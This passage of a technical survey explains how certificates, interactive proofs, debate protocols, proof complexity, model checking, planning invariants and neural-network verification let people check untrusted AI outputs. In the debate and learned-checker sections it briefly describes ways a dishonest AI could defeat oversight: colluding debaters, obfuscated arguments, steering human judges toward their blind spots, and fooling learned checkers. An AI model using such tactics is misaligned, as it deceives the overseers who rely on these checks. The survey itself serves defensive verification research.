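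Training determines only how often the model produces a proof that passes. A badly trained model, or one that meets an unfamiliar question, may fail to produce one, but it can't get a wrong answer accepted, except with the small probability that an interactive checker allows. The method needs a task for which someone has already designed a checker. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) makes this point about self-proving models, which learn to write proofs for computations that already have interactive proofs.

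Other researchers train the checker as well. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) sets up a game meant to teach both the prover and the checker a way of proving answers. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) also uses learned checkers, and contrasts them with the hand-written ones in self-proving models. Learned checkers could extend to tasks for which nobody can write a checker, but no general theorem guarantees that they are sound, so a capable prover may find inputs that fool them.

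*Neural Interactive Proofs* also distinguishes these methods from a "proof of inference", which certifies that a given model produced a given output. Such a proof would stop a company from secretly substituting a cheaper model, but it provides no evidence that the output is correct.

### Debate as a form of proof

IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem can fail when the correct answer depends on something the checker can only consult, such as human judgement. Sum-check shows why. The checker could compute *f*(40, 7), even though *x* and *y* stand for true or false, because it had the formula for *f*. A person can judge whether a contract clause is acceptable, but has no verdict for a clause that is "40" acceptable.

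In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Their analysis assumed that the systems had unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols in which the honest system needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Suppose AI system A claims that a contract with 1,024 clauses could cost a company at most £5 million, and system B disputes this. Estimating how much each clause could cost takes judgement. A states the running total after clause 512, and B says which half contains a mistake. A then gives the total at the middle of that half, and B again picks a half. After ten rounds, only one clause is left, with A's totals before and after it. A person reads that clause and decides whether A added the right amount.

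If A's totals are all correct, B can't win, because any clause it steers towards will be correct too. If the final total is wrong, at least one half of the range contains a mistake at every split, so an honest B can trace the mistake to a single clause. For a computation that takes *T* steps and uses memory *S*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the provers need time proportional to *T* log *T*, the judge needs time proportional to *S* log *T*, and the number of human judgements stays constant. They also prove a version for judgements that vary at random, and formalize its main theorem in Lean.

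The theorem holds only if one side is honest. If both AI systems want the company to sign a bad contract, B can agree with A, and the theorem guarantees nothing. This matters most after training, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues would involve no person and would trust A's output unless B pointed out a flaw.

The honest side also has to know how a person would judge each clause, and the argument has to break into steps that people could check given enough time. An AI system with a correct hunch but no such argument can't use the protocol. *How to Avoid Debate* describes a related weakness, the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a dishonest debater presents an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. In the contract example, B can find the mistake because it can work out every running total itself. In a long scientific argument, B might know that the conclusion is false without knowing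 which step is wrong.

*How to Avoid Debate* looks for protocols with only one prover that still let the computation consult an outside source such as human judgement. With one prover, no opponent points the judge to a bad clause. If one clause in 1,024 is bad, a judge who reads ten at random will miss it about 99 percent of the time. A protocol with one prover and few human judgements therefore has to assume something extra about the judgements or tolerate some bad clauses.

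All these methods assume that the checker performs its checks exactly as designed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies the case where the checker is a person who can make mistakes. Repeating a debate and taking the majority verdict reduces the effect of random slips. This doesn't help if people consistently misread a certain kind of clause, and a dishonest AI system that knew this would steer the debate towards those clauses.

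## Which properties of programs have short certificates

So far, people have been able to check proofs despite their length, but some true claims about programs may have no certificate that anyone could write down. A better prover or a faster checker would not help with those claims.

### Bugs and their absence

Suppose a function divides 100 by *a*² + 7, where *a* is its input. It uses 8-bit arithmetic, so numbers run from 0 to 255 and results wrap around at 256. If *a* is 53, then *a*² + 7 is 2,816, which is 11 × 256 and wraps around to 0, so the function divides by zero. The input 53 is therefore a certificate that the function has a bug.

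If the function divides by *a*² + 1 instead, it never fails, but no single input can certify that, because the certificate has to cover every input. Here a short argument covers them all. The square of an even number is a multiple of 4, and the square of an odd number is one more than a multiple of 4, so dividing *a*² + 1 by 4 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2. Wrapping around subtracts a multiple of 256, which doesn't change the remainder, so the result can't be 0. The same argument works for 64-bit arithmetic, where testing every input at a billion per second would take about 585 years. But it relies on a particular fact about squares, and another function may be safe without having a short proof.

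Complexity theorists sort questions by which of their answers have short certificates. *Proof Theory* (2017) describes the class NP as the problems for which a "yes" has a short proof, meaning one whose length is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the question. If a function always finishes quickly, "does it fail on some input?" is in NP, because a failing input proves the "yes". The class coNP contains the opposite questions, such as "does it work on every input?", for which a "no" has a short proof.

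Bugs can lack short certificates too when a system runs indefinitely. Suppose a device adds one to a 64-bit counter at every step and fails when the counter reaches its maximum. The shortest run that reaches the failure has about 1.8 × 10^19 steps. Deciding whether such devices can fail is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

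| Class | Example | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| NP | Does the function fail on some input? | For "yes", the input |
| coNP | Does the function work on every input? | For "no", the input; for "yes", nobody knows a kind that is always short |
| PSPACE | Does the device stay safe forever? | Nobody knows a kind that is always short for either answer |

Shamir's interactive proofs offer a way round the last row, but the prover may need exponential time to reply.

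### Cook and Reckhow's theorem

Most complexity theorists expect that NP and coNP differ, though nobody has proved it. In 1979 Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed that whether they differ is equivalent to a question about proofs. *The Cook-Reckhow definition* (Krajíček, 2019) explains their result.

A *tautology* is a formula that is true whatever values its variables take. The claim that the function above works on every input becomes a tautology if each bit of the input, and each bit the function computes, gets its own variable. Cook and Reckhow defined a *propositional proof system* as any polynomial-time checker that accepts at least one proof of every tautology and no proof of anything else. The definition covers textbook logic, resolution and some methods that calculate with polynomials. It also covers Lean, if proof length includes the steps the kernel has to compute.

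Cook and Reckhow proved that a proof system with polynomial-length proofs of every tautology exists exactly when NP = coNP. The proofs in such a system are short certificates for tautologies, so recognising tautologies is in NP. A computer can quickly translate any coNP question into a question of whether some formula is a tautology, so all of coNP is in NP, and the two classes are equal. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then tautologies have short certificates of some kind, and the program that checks them is the proof system.

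If NP and coNP differ, then for every checker people could choose, some tautologies have no short proofs. Greater intelligence wouldn't help the prover find them, because they don't exist.

The theorem concerns the worst formulas, however, and doesn't show whether the programs people want give rise to them. Researchers also know little about which proof systems are weak. Krajíček notes that nobody has ruled out short proofs of every tautology in textbook logic, though most researchers think this unlikely. It is also unknown whether there is a best proof system, one whose shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. According to *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds*, Cook and Reckhow suggested approaching the problem by studying increasingly strong systems.

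### The pigeonhole principle

The best-known test case is the *pigeonhole principle*, that *n* + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only *n* holes. Researchers write the opposite claim as a formula and ask a SAT solver to refute it. With pigeons *a*, *b* and *c* and two holes, the variable `a1` means *a* is in hole 1.

```
a1 or a2                  (a has a hole; likewise for b and c)
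not a1 or not b1          (a and b don't share hole 1; likewise for
                           the other pairs and for hole 2)
```

Haken proved in *The intractability of resolution* (1985) that no polynomial bounds the length of the shortest resolution proofs that the pigeonhole formulas are unsatisfiable. These formulas encode the false statement that *n* + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only *n* holes. Nordström and de Rezende state his result in *Lecture 20* (2023) as an exponential lower bound in *n*. But Cook and Pitassi, in *A feasibly constructive lower bound for resolution proofs* (1990), credit the exponential bounds to later authors.

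Nordström and de Rezende explain the reason with a courtroom game devised by Pudlák. A defendant claims to have fitted *n* + 1 pigeons into *n* holes, and a prosecutor asks questions such as "Is pigeon 5 in hole 3?" The prosecutor is forgetful, so he keeps notes, though he sometimes discards some. He follows an instruction book with a page for every set of notes he might hold. Any resolution proof yields such a book, with at most two pages per clause, so a short proof would give a short book.

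But the defendant can force every winning book to be long. Before the trial, he secretly assigns a quarter of the pigeons to random holes. For any other pigeon, he commits to a hole only after he has denied half the holes. To convict him, the prosecutor must at some point hold detailed notes on *n*/4 pigeons at once. Any one page of such notes is consistent with only a tiny fraction of his possible starting assignments, so the book needs exponentially many pages.

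In 1976 Cook found a short proof of the pigeonhole principle in a system that adds one rule to resolution, allowing a proof to define new variables. Suppose pigeons *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* each have their own hole among holes 1, 2 and 3. Removing pigeon *d* and hole 3, and moving any other pigeon in hole 3 to the hole *d* left, gives three pigeons that each have their own hole among two. Repeating this leaves two pigeons in one hole, which contradicts the assumption. The proof needs new variables to describe the pigeons' positions after each step.

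```
b2′ = b2 or (d2 and b3)
```

Pigeon *b* ends up in hole 2 if it was there already, or if *d* was in hole 2 and *b* was in hole 3. Four clauses express each definition. Adding them can't make a solvable formula unsolvable, because the new variable takes whatever value its definition gives.

*Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (Grosof, Zhang and Heule, 2022) gives a proof that adds 2,456,527 clauses to the formula for 101 pigeons and 100 holes, compared with 26,169,100 for Cook's proof. The new proof is smaller partly because it uses extra variables to express "at most one pigeon per hole" in fewer clauses. It still adds about five times as many clauses as the formula itself contains (505,101).

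The solvers CaDiCaL and Kissat produce proofs that grow exponentially, and beyond ten holes these are far longer than either of the hand-designed ones. The DRAT format allows new variables, so the usual checkers would accept the short proof. The solvers don't find it because, on these formulas, they essentially search only for resolution proofs.

The proof can also be short without new variables. Buss (1987), in *Polynomial size proofs of the propositional pigeonhole principle*, showed that ordinary textbook logic has polynomial-size proofs that work by counting the pigeons. But some additions to resolution don't help enough. Braun (2026), in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, studied a version of resolution that can also reason about whether the number of true variables in a group is even or odd, but can't define new variables. The formula Braun used gives each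 pigeon's hole number in binary. With 2^32 holes, Braun's bound implies that a proof in this system needs more than e^128 lines, or about 4 × 10^55. Claude and GPT models gave Braun substantial help with the mathematics, and Lean has checked the main results.

A recipient who wants short certificates should therefore accept proofs in a system that allows definitions, as Lean does. In Lean, one proof by induction can cover every number of holes, so it doesn't grow with *n*. The prover still has to find the right idea. An AI system that recognised a pigeonhole formula could print Cook's proof with a short script, as Grosof and colleagues did with theirs. The general theorems that AI provers needed for loops and for CertiCoq are ideas of the same kind.

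### What undecidability rules out

By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't. As Omohundro pointed out about the halting problem, this doesn't prevent us from proving a particular program safe. The remainder argument, for example, settled the question for one function without deciding it for any others.

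Rice's theorem implies that every sound checker must reject some safe programs, whatever certificate comes with them. Suppose a sound checker accepted some certificate for every program that never crashes. Then anyone could take an arbitrary program and alternate between two searches. One would run the program on more and more inputs for more and more steps, looking for a crash. The other would try every possible string as a certificate, from the shortest upwards. One of the searches would always succeed, so together they would decide whether an arbitrary program can crash, which is impossible by Rice's theorem.

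The certificate for a short program may be enormous. The Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about the divisors of each whole number. A few lines of code can test the numbers in turn and stop at the first that breaks the inequality. Any proof that this program runs forever also proves the Riemann Hypothesis, and the only formal proof so far has about 17 million lines.

Rice's theorem applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle an algorithm can decide whether it will ever reach an unsafe one. Every safe program therefore has a certificate, but the certificate may be very long.

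### Three checks instead of endless runs

The usual way to keep the certificate short is to find an *inductive invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every step and rules out the bad states. For a server that must never have more than five open connections, the bad states are those with six or more.

```
free := 5;  busy := 0
repeat forever:
    wait for a message
    if it is "open" and free > 0:
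        free := free − 1;  busy := busy + 1
    if it is "close" and busy > 0:
        busy := busy − 1;  free := free + 1
```

After 100 messages there are 2^100 possible histories, and the server never stops, so nobody can test them all. The requirement `busy ≤ 5` can't serve as the invariant by itself. If `free` were 3 and `busy` were 5, the requirement would hold, but the next "open" message would make `busy` 6. The server never gets into that state, but a proof that assumes only the requirement can't rule it out, so the invariant must also include a fact that does.

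```
free + busy = 5   and   free ≥ 0
```

- At the start, 5 + 0 = 5 and 5 ≥ 0.
- Each message moves one connection between the two counts, so the sum stays the same, and `free` goes down only when it is above 0.
- If the sum is 5 and `free` is at least 0, then `busy` is at most 5.

*Stratified Certification for k-Induction* (2022) calls these the initiation, consecution and consistency checks. Together they cover every run of any length.

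Every safe system with finite memory has an inductive invariant, because the set of all the states it can reach is one. But that set may be far too large to list, and it may have no short description. If a short description always existed, anyone could settle any PSPACE question by guessing the description and answering three coNP questions, which most complexity theorists doubt is possible.

Even a short invariant can be hard to check. The consecution check requires showing that no state satisfying the invariant can step to one that doesn't. This takes a line of algebra for the server, but for a processor design it is a large coNP problem. The recipient can give it to a SAT solver, but the solver may take a long time and the recipient then has to trust it. Alternatively, the prover can send an unsatisfiability proof for each of the three checks. The recipient then needs only a small checker,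 but the certificate includes a record of the solver's search, which may be much longer than the invariant.

### Certificates in hardware competitions

Model checkers search for a run that takes a design into a bad state, or prove that none exists. In 2024, the Hardware Model Checking Competition required certificates for the first time, in its track for circuits described gate by gate. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results on 319 problems, including open-source processor cores.

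For an unsafe design, the certificate is a run that ends in a bad state, which the checker simulates. For a safe design, the certificate is a second circuit with its own safety property. The checker builds five formulas and gives them to Kissat. Three establish that every run of the design corresponds to a run of the second circuit, and that the design is safe if the second circuit is. The other two establish that the second circuit's property holds at the start and that every step preserves it. A quick extra test checks that the second circuit's starting values don't depend on one another in a loop.

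These certificates were compact circuits, with on average 1.74 times as many gates as the design. More than 80 percent had fewer than twice as many, and some were smaller than the design because a certificate can leave out parts that don't affect the property. Checking all the certificates from the winning model checker, rIC3, added 34 percent to its solving time. Even when the time limit included checking, rIC3 solved more of both the 2020 and 2024 problems than the 2020 winner, which produced no certificates.

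| Problems | rIC3 | rIC3, counting only checked answers | 2020 winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 324 from 2020 | 297 | 296 | 261 |
| 319 from 2024 | 243 | 242 | 227 |

Relative to solving, checking a hardware certificate takes much less computation than checking the Schur proof, mainly because the certificate contains an invariant instead of a search log. But the checker accepts Kissat's result that the five formulas have no solution without verifying it. Froleyks and colleagues want a fully verified checker eventually.

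Certificate size was a poor guide to how hard a certificate was to check. One model checker produced a certificate of more than seven million gates for a design with fewer than two thousand, yet checking it took under 15 minutes, less time than the model checker had needed. Two certificates that were 20 percent smaller than their designs took unusually long to check. *Challenging Certificates from Model Checking* (Froleyks, Yu and Biere, 2025) collected 20 of the hardest formulas as test problems for SAT solvers. In one case, rIC3 had solved the original problem in 0.64 seconds, but the older solver MiniSat couldn't finish a single check of its certificate in ten hours. MiniSat failed on 11 of the 20, whereas Kissat had checked every valid certificate in the competition within the same limit. The time needed to check an invariant therefore depends heavily on the recipient's solver.

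The checks found that 44 of 1,536 certificates were invalid. Eight of those were supposed counterexamples for designs that other model checkers had proved safe. Before the competition, the organisers tested the entrants on random circuits, and at first every model checker produced some invalid certificates.

The entrants did better in 2025. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, report that 9 of 992 certificates for safe designs and 23 of 833 for unsafe ones were incorrect. Checking took 33 hours, compared with 900 for solving. This comparison makes checking look faster relative to solving than it is, because the 900 hours include problems that the model checkers never solved and a track where safe answers needed no certificate.

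According to *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026), the software verification competition also requires certificates. The certificate is a path to the violation for an unsafe program and usually the verifier's invariants for a safe one. The paper turns C programs into circuits so that hardware model checkers can analyse them. It translates the counterexamples back into C but leaves translating the invariants for later work, and researchers still disagree about the best format for them.

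### Six properties compared

The table lists what a prover would have to send for six kinds of property. The entries for termination, information flow and running time are rough descriptions for simple programs, because nobody has measured these three on a common set of programs.

| Property | Certificate | Usual size | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and memory safety | Types and bounds at each loop, often with a proof | From about an eighth of the code (compiled Java) to three times the code (the 1996 packet filters) | Milliseconds for small programs |
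| Termination | A quantity that falls on every pass and can't fall forever | Often one expression per loop | Like checking an invariant |
| Functional correctness | Invariants and a proof that the program meets its specification | About 1.5 to 4 times the program in small projects, with no upper limit | About 0.1 seconds per line of model for Cedar |
| Information flow between users | Secrecy labels, or a proof about pairs of runs | Small for labels; like functional correctness for pairs | One pass for labels; like functional correctness for pairs |
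| Running time | An invariant that counts steps | Often one more expression per loop | Like checking an invariant |
| Absence of any harmful behaviour | None, because nobody can state the property formally | Not applicable | Not applicable |

A compiler can supply most of a memory-safety certificate, as Touchstone did, but the length of a functional correctness certificate can range from one line to an entire library of proofs.

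A run that reaches a forbidden address certifies that a program violates memory safety, but running a program for a billion steps doesn't show that it never terminates. The certificate that a program can run forever is usually a run that returns to an earlier state, from which it can repeat endlessly. A certificate that a program stops needs a quantity that keeps falling, such as the number of items left to search in a loop that halves that number, rounding down, on each pass.

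```
while size > 0:
    size := size div 2
```

`size` is a whole number that falls on each pass and never goes below 0, so the loop must stop. To bound the running time as well, let *k* be the number of passes so far. If `size` starts at 1,000, then `size` × 2^*k* never exceeds 1,000. Another pass requires `size` to be at least 1, so 2^*k* is at most 1,000 and *k* is at most 9. The loop therefore runs at most ten times. A limit in seconds would also need a model of the processor, including how long it waits for memory.

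Hardware engineers also ask whether a design will always eventually respond. Preiner and colleagues ran a competition track for such properties in 2025, but it required certificates only for violations. *Certifying rlive* (Sindoni, Griggio and Tonetta, 2025) shows how to produce certificates that such properties hold, for one algorithm, rlive. The algorithm searches for an endless run that violates the property and rules out groups of states from which no such run can continue. These groups contain enough information for a formal proof that the theorem prover PVS can check.

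Information flow concerns pairs of runs. If one user's secret can affect what another user sees, the certificate is two runs whose inputs differ only in the secret but which show the second user different things. To certify that this never happens, a programmer can label variables as secret or public and have a checker reject any program in which secret data can influence a public variable. The checker is fast but rejects some safe programs.

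```
if secret > 0:  shown := 1
else:           shown := 1
```

A simple label checker rejects this code because `shown` depends on a test of the secret, even though its value is always 1. A proof that compares two runs directly would succeed, but the prover has to find an invariant relating their states.

Nobody can certify that a program is free of all harmful behaviour, because a certificate proves a formal statement and no formal statement covers every harm. People can instead list particular harms, such as opening a network connection or writing outside a given folder, and the absence of each can have a short certificate like the one for memory safety. A program with many such certificates could still do harm in a way that nobody listed.

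## Certificates for plans and for neural networks

An AI system that controls a robot returns a plan instead of a program, and the plan can serve as its own certificate. The checker simulates the plan step by step from the initial state and confirms that it reaches the goal without passing through a forbidden state.

In classical planning, the simplest kind, nothing is random. True-or-false variables describe the state, and each action has conditions that must hold before it can be taken and effects that change the variables. For example, a laboratory robot might have four actions.

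```
open door      needs: sample stored    effect: door open
close door                             effect: door closed
take sample    needs: door closed      effect: sample out
store sample                           effect: sample stored

forbidden:     door open and sample out
```

Suppose the door is closed and the sample stored. The plan "take sample, store sample, open door" passes the check. The plan "take sample, open door" fails at its second step because the sample is no longer stored. Planning researchers routinely use programs such as VAL for such checks, as Dold, Helmert and colleagues note in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025). The check takes time proportional to the length of the plan, but it tests the plan against a model of the laboratory. If a draught can blow the real door open, a plan that passes may still be unsafe. Like the certificates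 in the guaranteed safe AI proposal, every certificate in this section holds only relative to a model.

Some plans are far longer than the problems they solve. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs has 2^*n* − 1 moves, so with 64 discs nobody could write the plan out or simulate it. But it has a short description: to move *n* discs, move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the *n* − 1 discs onto it. A proof by induction shows that this works for any number of discs. It is unlikely, though, that every exponentially long plan has a short description. *Reactive plans*, which specify what to do in each state instead of listing steps, don't solve this problem because, according to *Algorithms and Limits for Compact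 Plan Representations*, they can't in general be compact, efficient and correct at the same time.

### Showing that no plan reaches a bad state

If the robot's owner can show that no sequence of actions leads to a forbidden state, it doesn't matter which plan an untrusted AI system chooses. Planning researchers treat the forbidden state as a goal and prove that the resulting planning problem has no solution. The certificate is an inductive invariant, as it was for the server with five connections. In the laboratory, the invariant is "the door is closed or the sample is stored".

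The invariant holds at the start. Opening the door preserves it because the door can be opened only when the sample is stored, and taking the sample preserves it because the sample can be taken only when the door is closed. The other two actions each make one half of it true. The invariant is false in the forbidden state, so no plan can reach that state. If 50 more variables described the rest of the laboratory, there would be 2^52 states, about 4.5 quadrillion, but the certificate would still be one line.

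Planning problems, like programs, may have no short certificate, as Wang and Abdulaziz note in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025). Even a short invariant can be hard to check, so Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (2017), restricted invariants to forms that a program can check efficiently. They found that producing the certificates added tolerable overhead and that checking them was feasible in practice.

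Dold and colleagues extended the idea to costs. Suppose each move costs a robot 1 and takes it at most one room along a corridor. The invariant "the cost so far is at least the number of rooms from the start" holds at the beginning and after every move, so no plan can reach a room five rooms from the start for less than 5. Their certificate contains an invariant about states and costs, and a separate proof for each of the three checks that an inductive invariant must pass. A checker for pseudo-Boolean proofs verifies all three in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the certificate.

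The team also showed how A*, a standard search method, can write such a certificate as it runs. The certificate has an entry for every state the search expands, so it grows with the search, like a SAT solver's log. The search also relies on estimates of the remaining cost, which need their own proofs. Some of these proofs are compact. For example, one type of estimate considers only a few variables, so a single invariant covers every state with the same values for those variables.

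Real actions take time and can overlap. Wang and Abdulaziz certify that planning problems with such actions have no solution by translating them into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and using existing certificates for those automata. The certificate applies to the original problem only if the translation is correct, so they proved the translation correct in Isabelle.

### Keeping a system within bounds

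Temperatures, speeds and positions vary continuously, so the checker can't go through the states one by one. Suppose a room is *x* degrees warmer than its target, with *x* negative when the room is too cold. The heating and cooling system changes the temperature by −*x* degrees per minute. Draughts and sunlight add a disturbance *w* of −1 to 1 degree per minute. The room starts within 1 degree of the target and must always stay less than 3 degrees from it.

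A *barrier function* is a formula that is at most zero in every starting state, is above zero in every forbidden state, and can never rise through zero. Here *B* = *x*² − 4 works.

```
start,      |x| ≤ 1:   B ≤ 1 − 4 = −3
forbidden,  |x| ≥ 3:   B ≥ 9 − 4 = 5
boundary,   |x| = 2:   rate of change of B = 2x(−x + w)

= −8 + 2xw ≤ −8 + 4 = −4
```

Whenever the room is exactly 2 degrees from the target, *B* is falling, so the temperature moves back and never gets 3 degrees away. Three inequalities prove this for every possible sequence of draughts.

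The same barrier function lets people use a controller they don't trust. If the room is 2 degrees too warm, the checker can accept any action that would by itself cool the room by more than 1 degree per minute, because no disturbance can then push *B* above zero.

A *Lyapunov function* is a certificate that a system returns to its target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases over time until the system reaches the target. For a room that is *x* degrees off its target temperature, with no disturbances, *V* = *x*² changes at a rate of −2*x*² per minute, which is negative unless *x* is zero. A room that starts 1 degree off is therefore about 0.05 degrees off after three minutes.

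The size of these certificates depends on the kind of system. For a linear system with *d* variables, a quadratic Lyapunov function has *d*(*d* + 1)/2 coefficients. With 100 variables, that is 5,050 numbers, and the checker tests one property of a matrix in roughly a million arithmetic operations. For systems with polynomial equations, the prover can show that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For example, *x*² − 2*x* + 2 equals (*x* − 1)² + 1. Writing a general degree-four polynomial in 100 variables this way takes a table of about 13 million numbers, and some polynomials that are never negative aren't sums of squares.

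When no such algebra is available, the checker may have to divide the space into small cells and bound the function on each one. With 100 cells per variable, ten variables require 10^20 cells. Some engineers instead train a neural network to act as the barrier function. This makes the certificate easier to find, but checking its inequalities requires proving properties of the network.

### Bounding the chance of failure

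If every step carries some risk, nobody can prove that failure is impossible, but a certificate can still put an upper bound on its probability. Suppose a robot starts 10 centimetres from a ledge. Each step takes it 1 centimetre further away with probability 2/3 and 1 centimetre closer with probability 1/3. Let *V* = 1/2^*m* when the robot is *m* centimetres from the ledge, so *V* halves when the robot moves away and doubles when it moves closer.

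```
expected next value of V = 2/3 × V/2 + 1/3 × 2V = V
```

A function like *V*, whose expected value never rises, is called a *supermartingale*. It starts at 1/1,024 and reaches 1 at the ledge. Over a large number of runs in which the robot stops if it reaches the ledge, the average of *V* stays at 1/1,024. Every run that has reached the ledge contributes 1 to the total, so at most one run in 1,024 ever reaches it, however long the robot walks. The checker only has to confirm the line above and the values at the start and the ledge. With many variables, this is difficult for the same reason as with barrier functions, since the checker must prove an inequality over a whole region. It must also calculate an average at every point.

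A *Markov decision process* adds choices. It has a finite list of states, and each action available in a state leads to each possible next state with a known probability. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) certifies the probability of reaching a target by giving each state a number, *x*(state). Its example has three states, which can stand for a robot that is finished (*z*), still working (*s*) or broken (*t*). One action leads from *s* to each of the three states with probability 1/3, and the other leads straight to *t*. The certificate gives the chance of breaking as 0 from *z*, 1/2 from *s* and 1 from *t*.

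```
mixed action:    1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/2
direct action:   1
```

If the robot may use only the mixed action, the checker accepts *x*(*s*) = 1/2 as an upper bound because 0.5/3 + 1/3 is no more than 1/2. It rejects 0.4 because 0.4/3 + 1/3 is about 0.47. If an untrusted AI system can choose either action, the checker must use the larger result, so it accepts only *x*(*s*) = 1.

Lower bounds need more evidence. If the prover gave every state the number 1, each number would equal the average of the numbers that follow it, even for a finished robot that can never break. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a second number for each state, an upper limit on its distance from the target. A state that can't reach the target is infinitely far from it, so the certificate can't give it a positive probability. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov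 Decision Processes* (2025) compares these certificates with an alternative based on linear programming, which covers only the starting state and one chosen bound.

Chatterjee and colleagues' tools correctly solved and certified 396 of 447 test problems. Tiny rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic often made certificates invalid, so the team adjusted the rounding and checked the results with exact fractions. Their checker, which they proved sound in Isabelle, usually finished within 30 seconds on problems with up to about a million states. Producing certificates usually reached the 15-minute time limit on problems with more than ten million states. Each new yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, so 24 such variables can give almost 17 million.

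### Why bounds on neural networks are hard to prove

Many neural networks use ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A typical safety question is whether a network's output can exceed a limit for any input in a given region, such as all small changes to a photograph. If it can, an input that makes the output exceed the limit is a short certificate of that fact, just as an input that triggers a bug is a short certificate that a program has the bug.

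In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, because a network can encode the logical formulas that SAT solvers work on. In a simplified version of the argument, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1.

```
for the clause "x or not y":   c = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − (1 − y))
for each variable x:           p = x − ReLU(2x − 1)
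output of the network:         sum of every c − sum of every p
```

When the inputs are 0 or 1, *c* is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The value *p* is 0 when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it penalizes any input that is neither true nor false. The output therefore equals the number of clauses if the inputs satisfy the whole formula, and is lower otherwise. A proof that the output always stays below the number of clauses also proves that the formula has no solution. If NP and coNP differ, some true bounds on ReLU networks have no short certificates.

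### A tree of cases

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced certificates for these bounds, which the verifier Marabou produces. They work because a network becomes a linear formula once we know which neurons are on (have positive weighted sums). The following network has two neurons and an input *x* between −1 and 1, and the claim is that *y* never exceeds 1/2.

```
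f1 = ReLU(x)
f2 = ReLU(x − 1/2)
y  = f1 − 2·f2
```

If the checker uses only linear limits on each neuron, the best limit on `f1` allows it to be 3/4 when *x* is 1/2, so the limits don't rule out *y* being 3/4. The certificate therefore considers two cases, one with the first neuron on and one with it off.

- If *x* ≤ 0, then `f1` is 0. Since `f2` ≥ 0, *y* is at most 0.
- If *x* ≥ 0, then `f1` equals *x*. Adding `f2` ≥ 0 and `f2` ≥ *x* − 1/2 gives 2·`f2` ≥ *x* − 1/2, so *y* is at most *x* − (*x* − 1/2) = 1/2.

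For each case, the certificate only has to list how many times to add each known inequality. In the case *x* ≥ 0, it adds each of the two inequalities once. Such a list exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, a result called the Farkas lemma. The checker confirms that the splits cover every possibility, then does the multiplications and additions for each case.

A proof about a network with 300 neurons could in principle need 2^300 cases. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the number of splits largely determines the size of Marabou's proofs. Verifiers avoid most splits by first proving that some neurons are always on or always off within the region. Each of these smaller proofs needs its own list of multipliers, so the certificate can still be very long.

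### Measured proof sizes

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, trimmed Marabou's proofs much as other tools trim SAT proofs, by discarding every lemma that the final contradictions didn't use. They then looked for lemmas that were used but not needed. Suppose a case requires a sum to be negative, and the sum is −2. If removing a lemma would raise the sum only to −1, the proof doesn't need that lemma.

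The table gives averages for five of their six sets of test problems. Proof size is the number of lists of multipliers, and the last column gives the time Marabou took to verify the network while trimming the proof.

| Networks | ReLU neurons | Proof size, untrimmed | Proof size, trimmed | Checking, untrimmed | Checking, trimmed | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s | 0.58 s |
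| Sentence classification | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s | 15 s |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 65 to 198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 s | 2.6 s | 93 s |
| Drone collision avoidance | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 7.8 s | 295 s |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s | 1,583 s |

After trimming, checking took roughly 3 to 19 percent as long as verifying. Before trimming, the digit proofs took 27 minutes to check on average, longer than the 21 minutes Marabou needed to verify the networks. As with the hardware certificates, proof size is a poor predictor of checking time. The digit proofs have fewer lists than the drone proofs, but the lists are longer because the networks are larger.

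Memory was the other limit. Each list for a drone network has about 600 numbers, one for each equation that describes the network, although many can be zero. Without trimming, 57 of 180 questions about these networks ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes. With the simplest form of trimming, none did, and Marabou proved the property for 107 questions instead of 82, while another 29 reached the five-hour time limit.

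The largest of these networks has 1,750 neurons, while large language models have millions. Each digit question covered only whether small changes to one image could make the network mistake it for one particular wrong digit. Isac and colleagues left out the networks in the field's annual competition that were too large for the proof-producing version of Marabou. These results make certificates plausible for a small controller, such as one that steers a robot, but are no evidence that the method could cover the whole behaviour of a language model.

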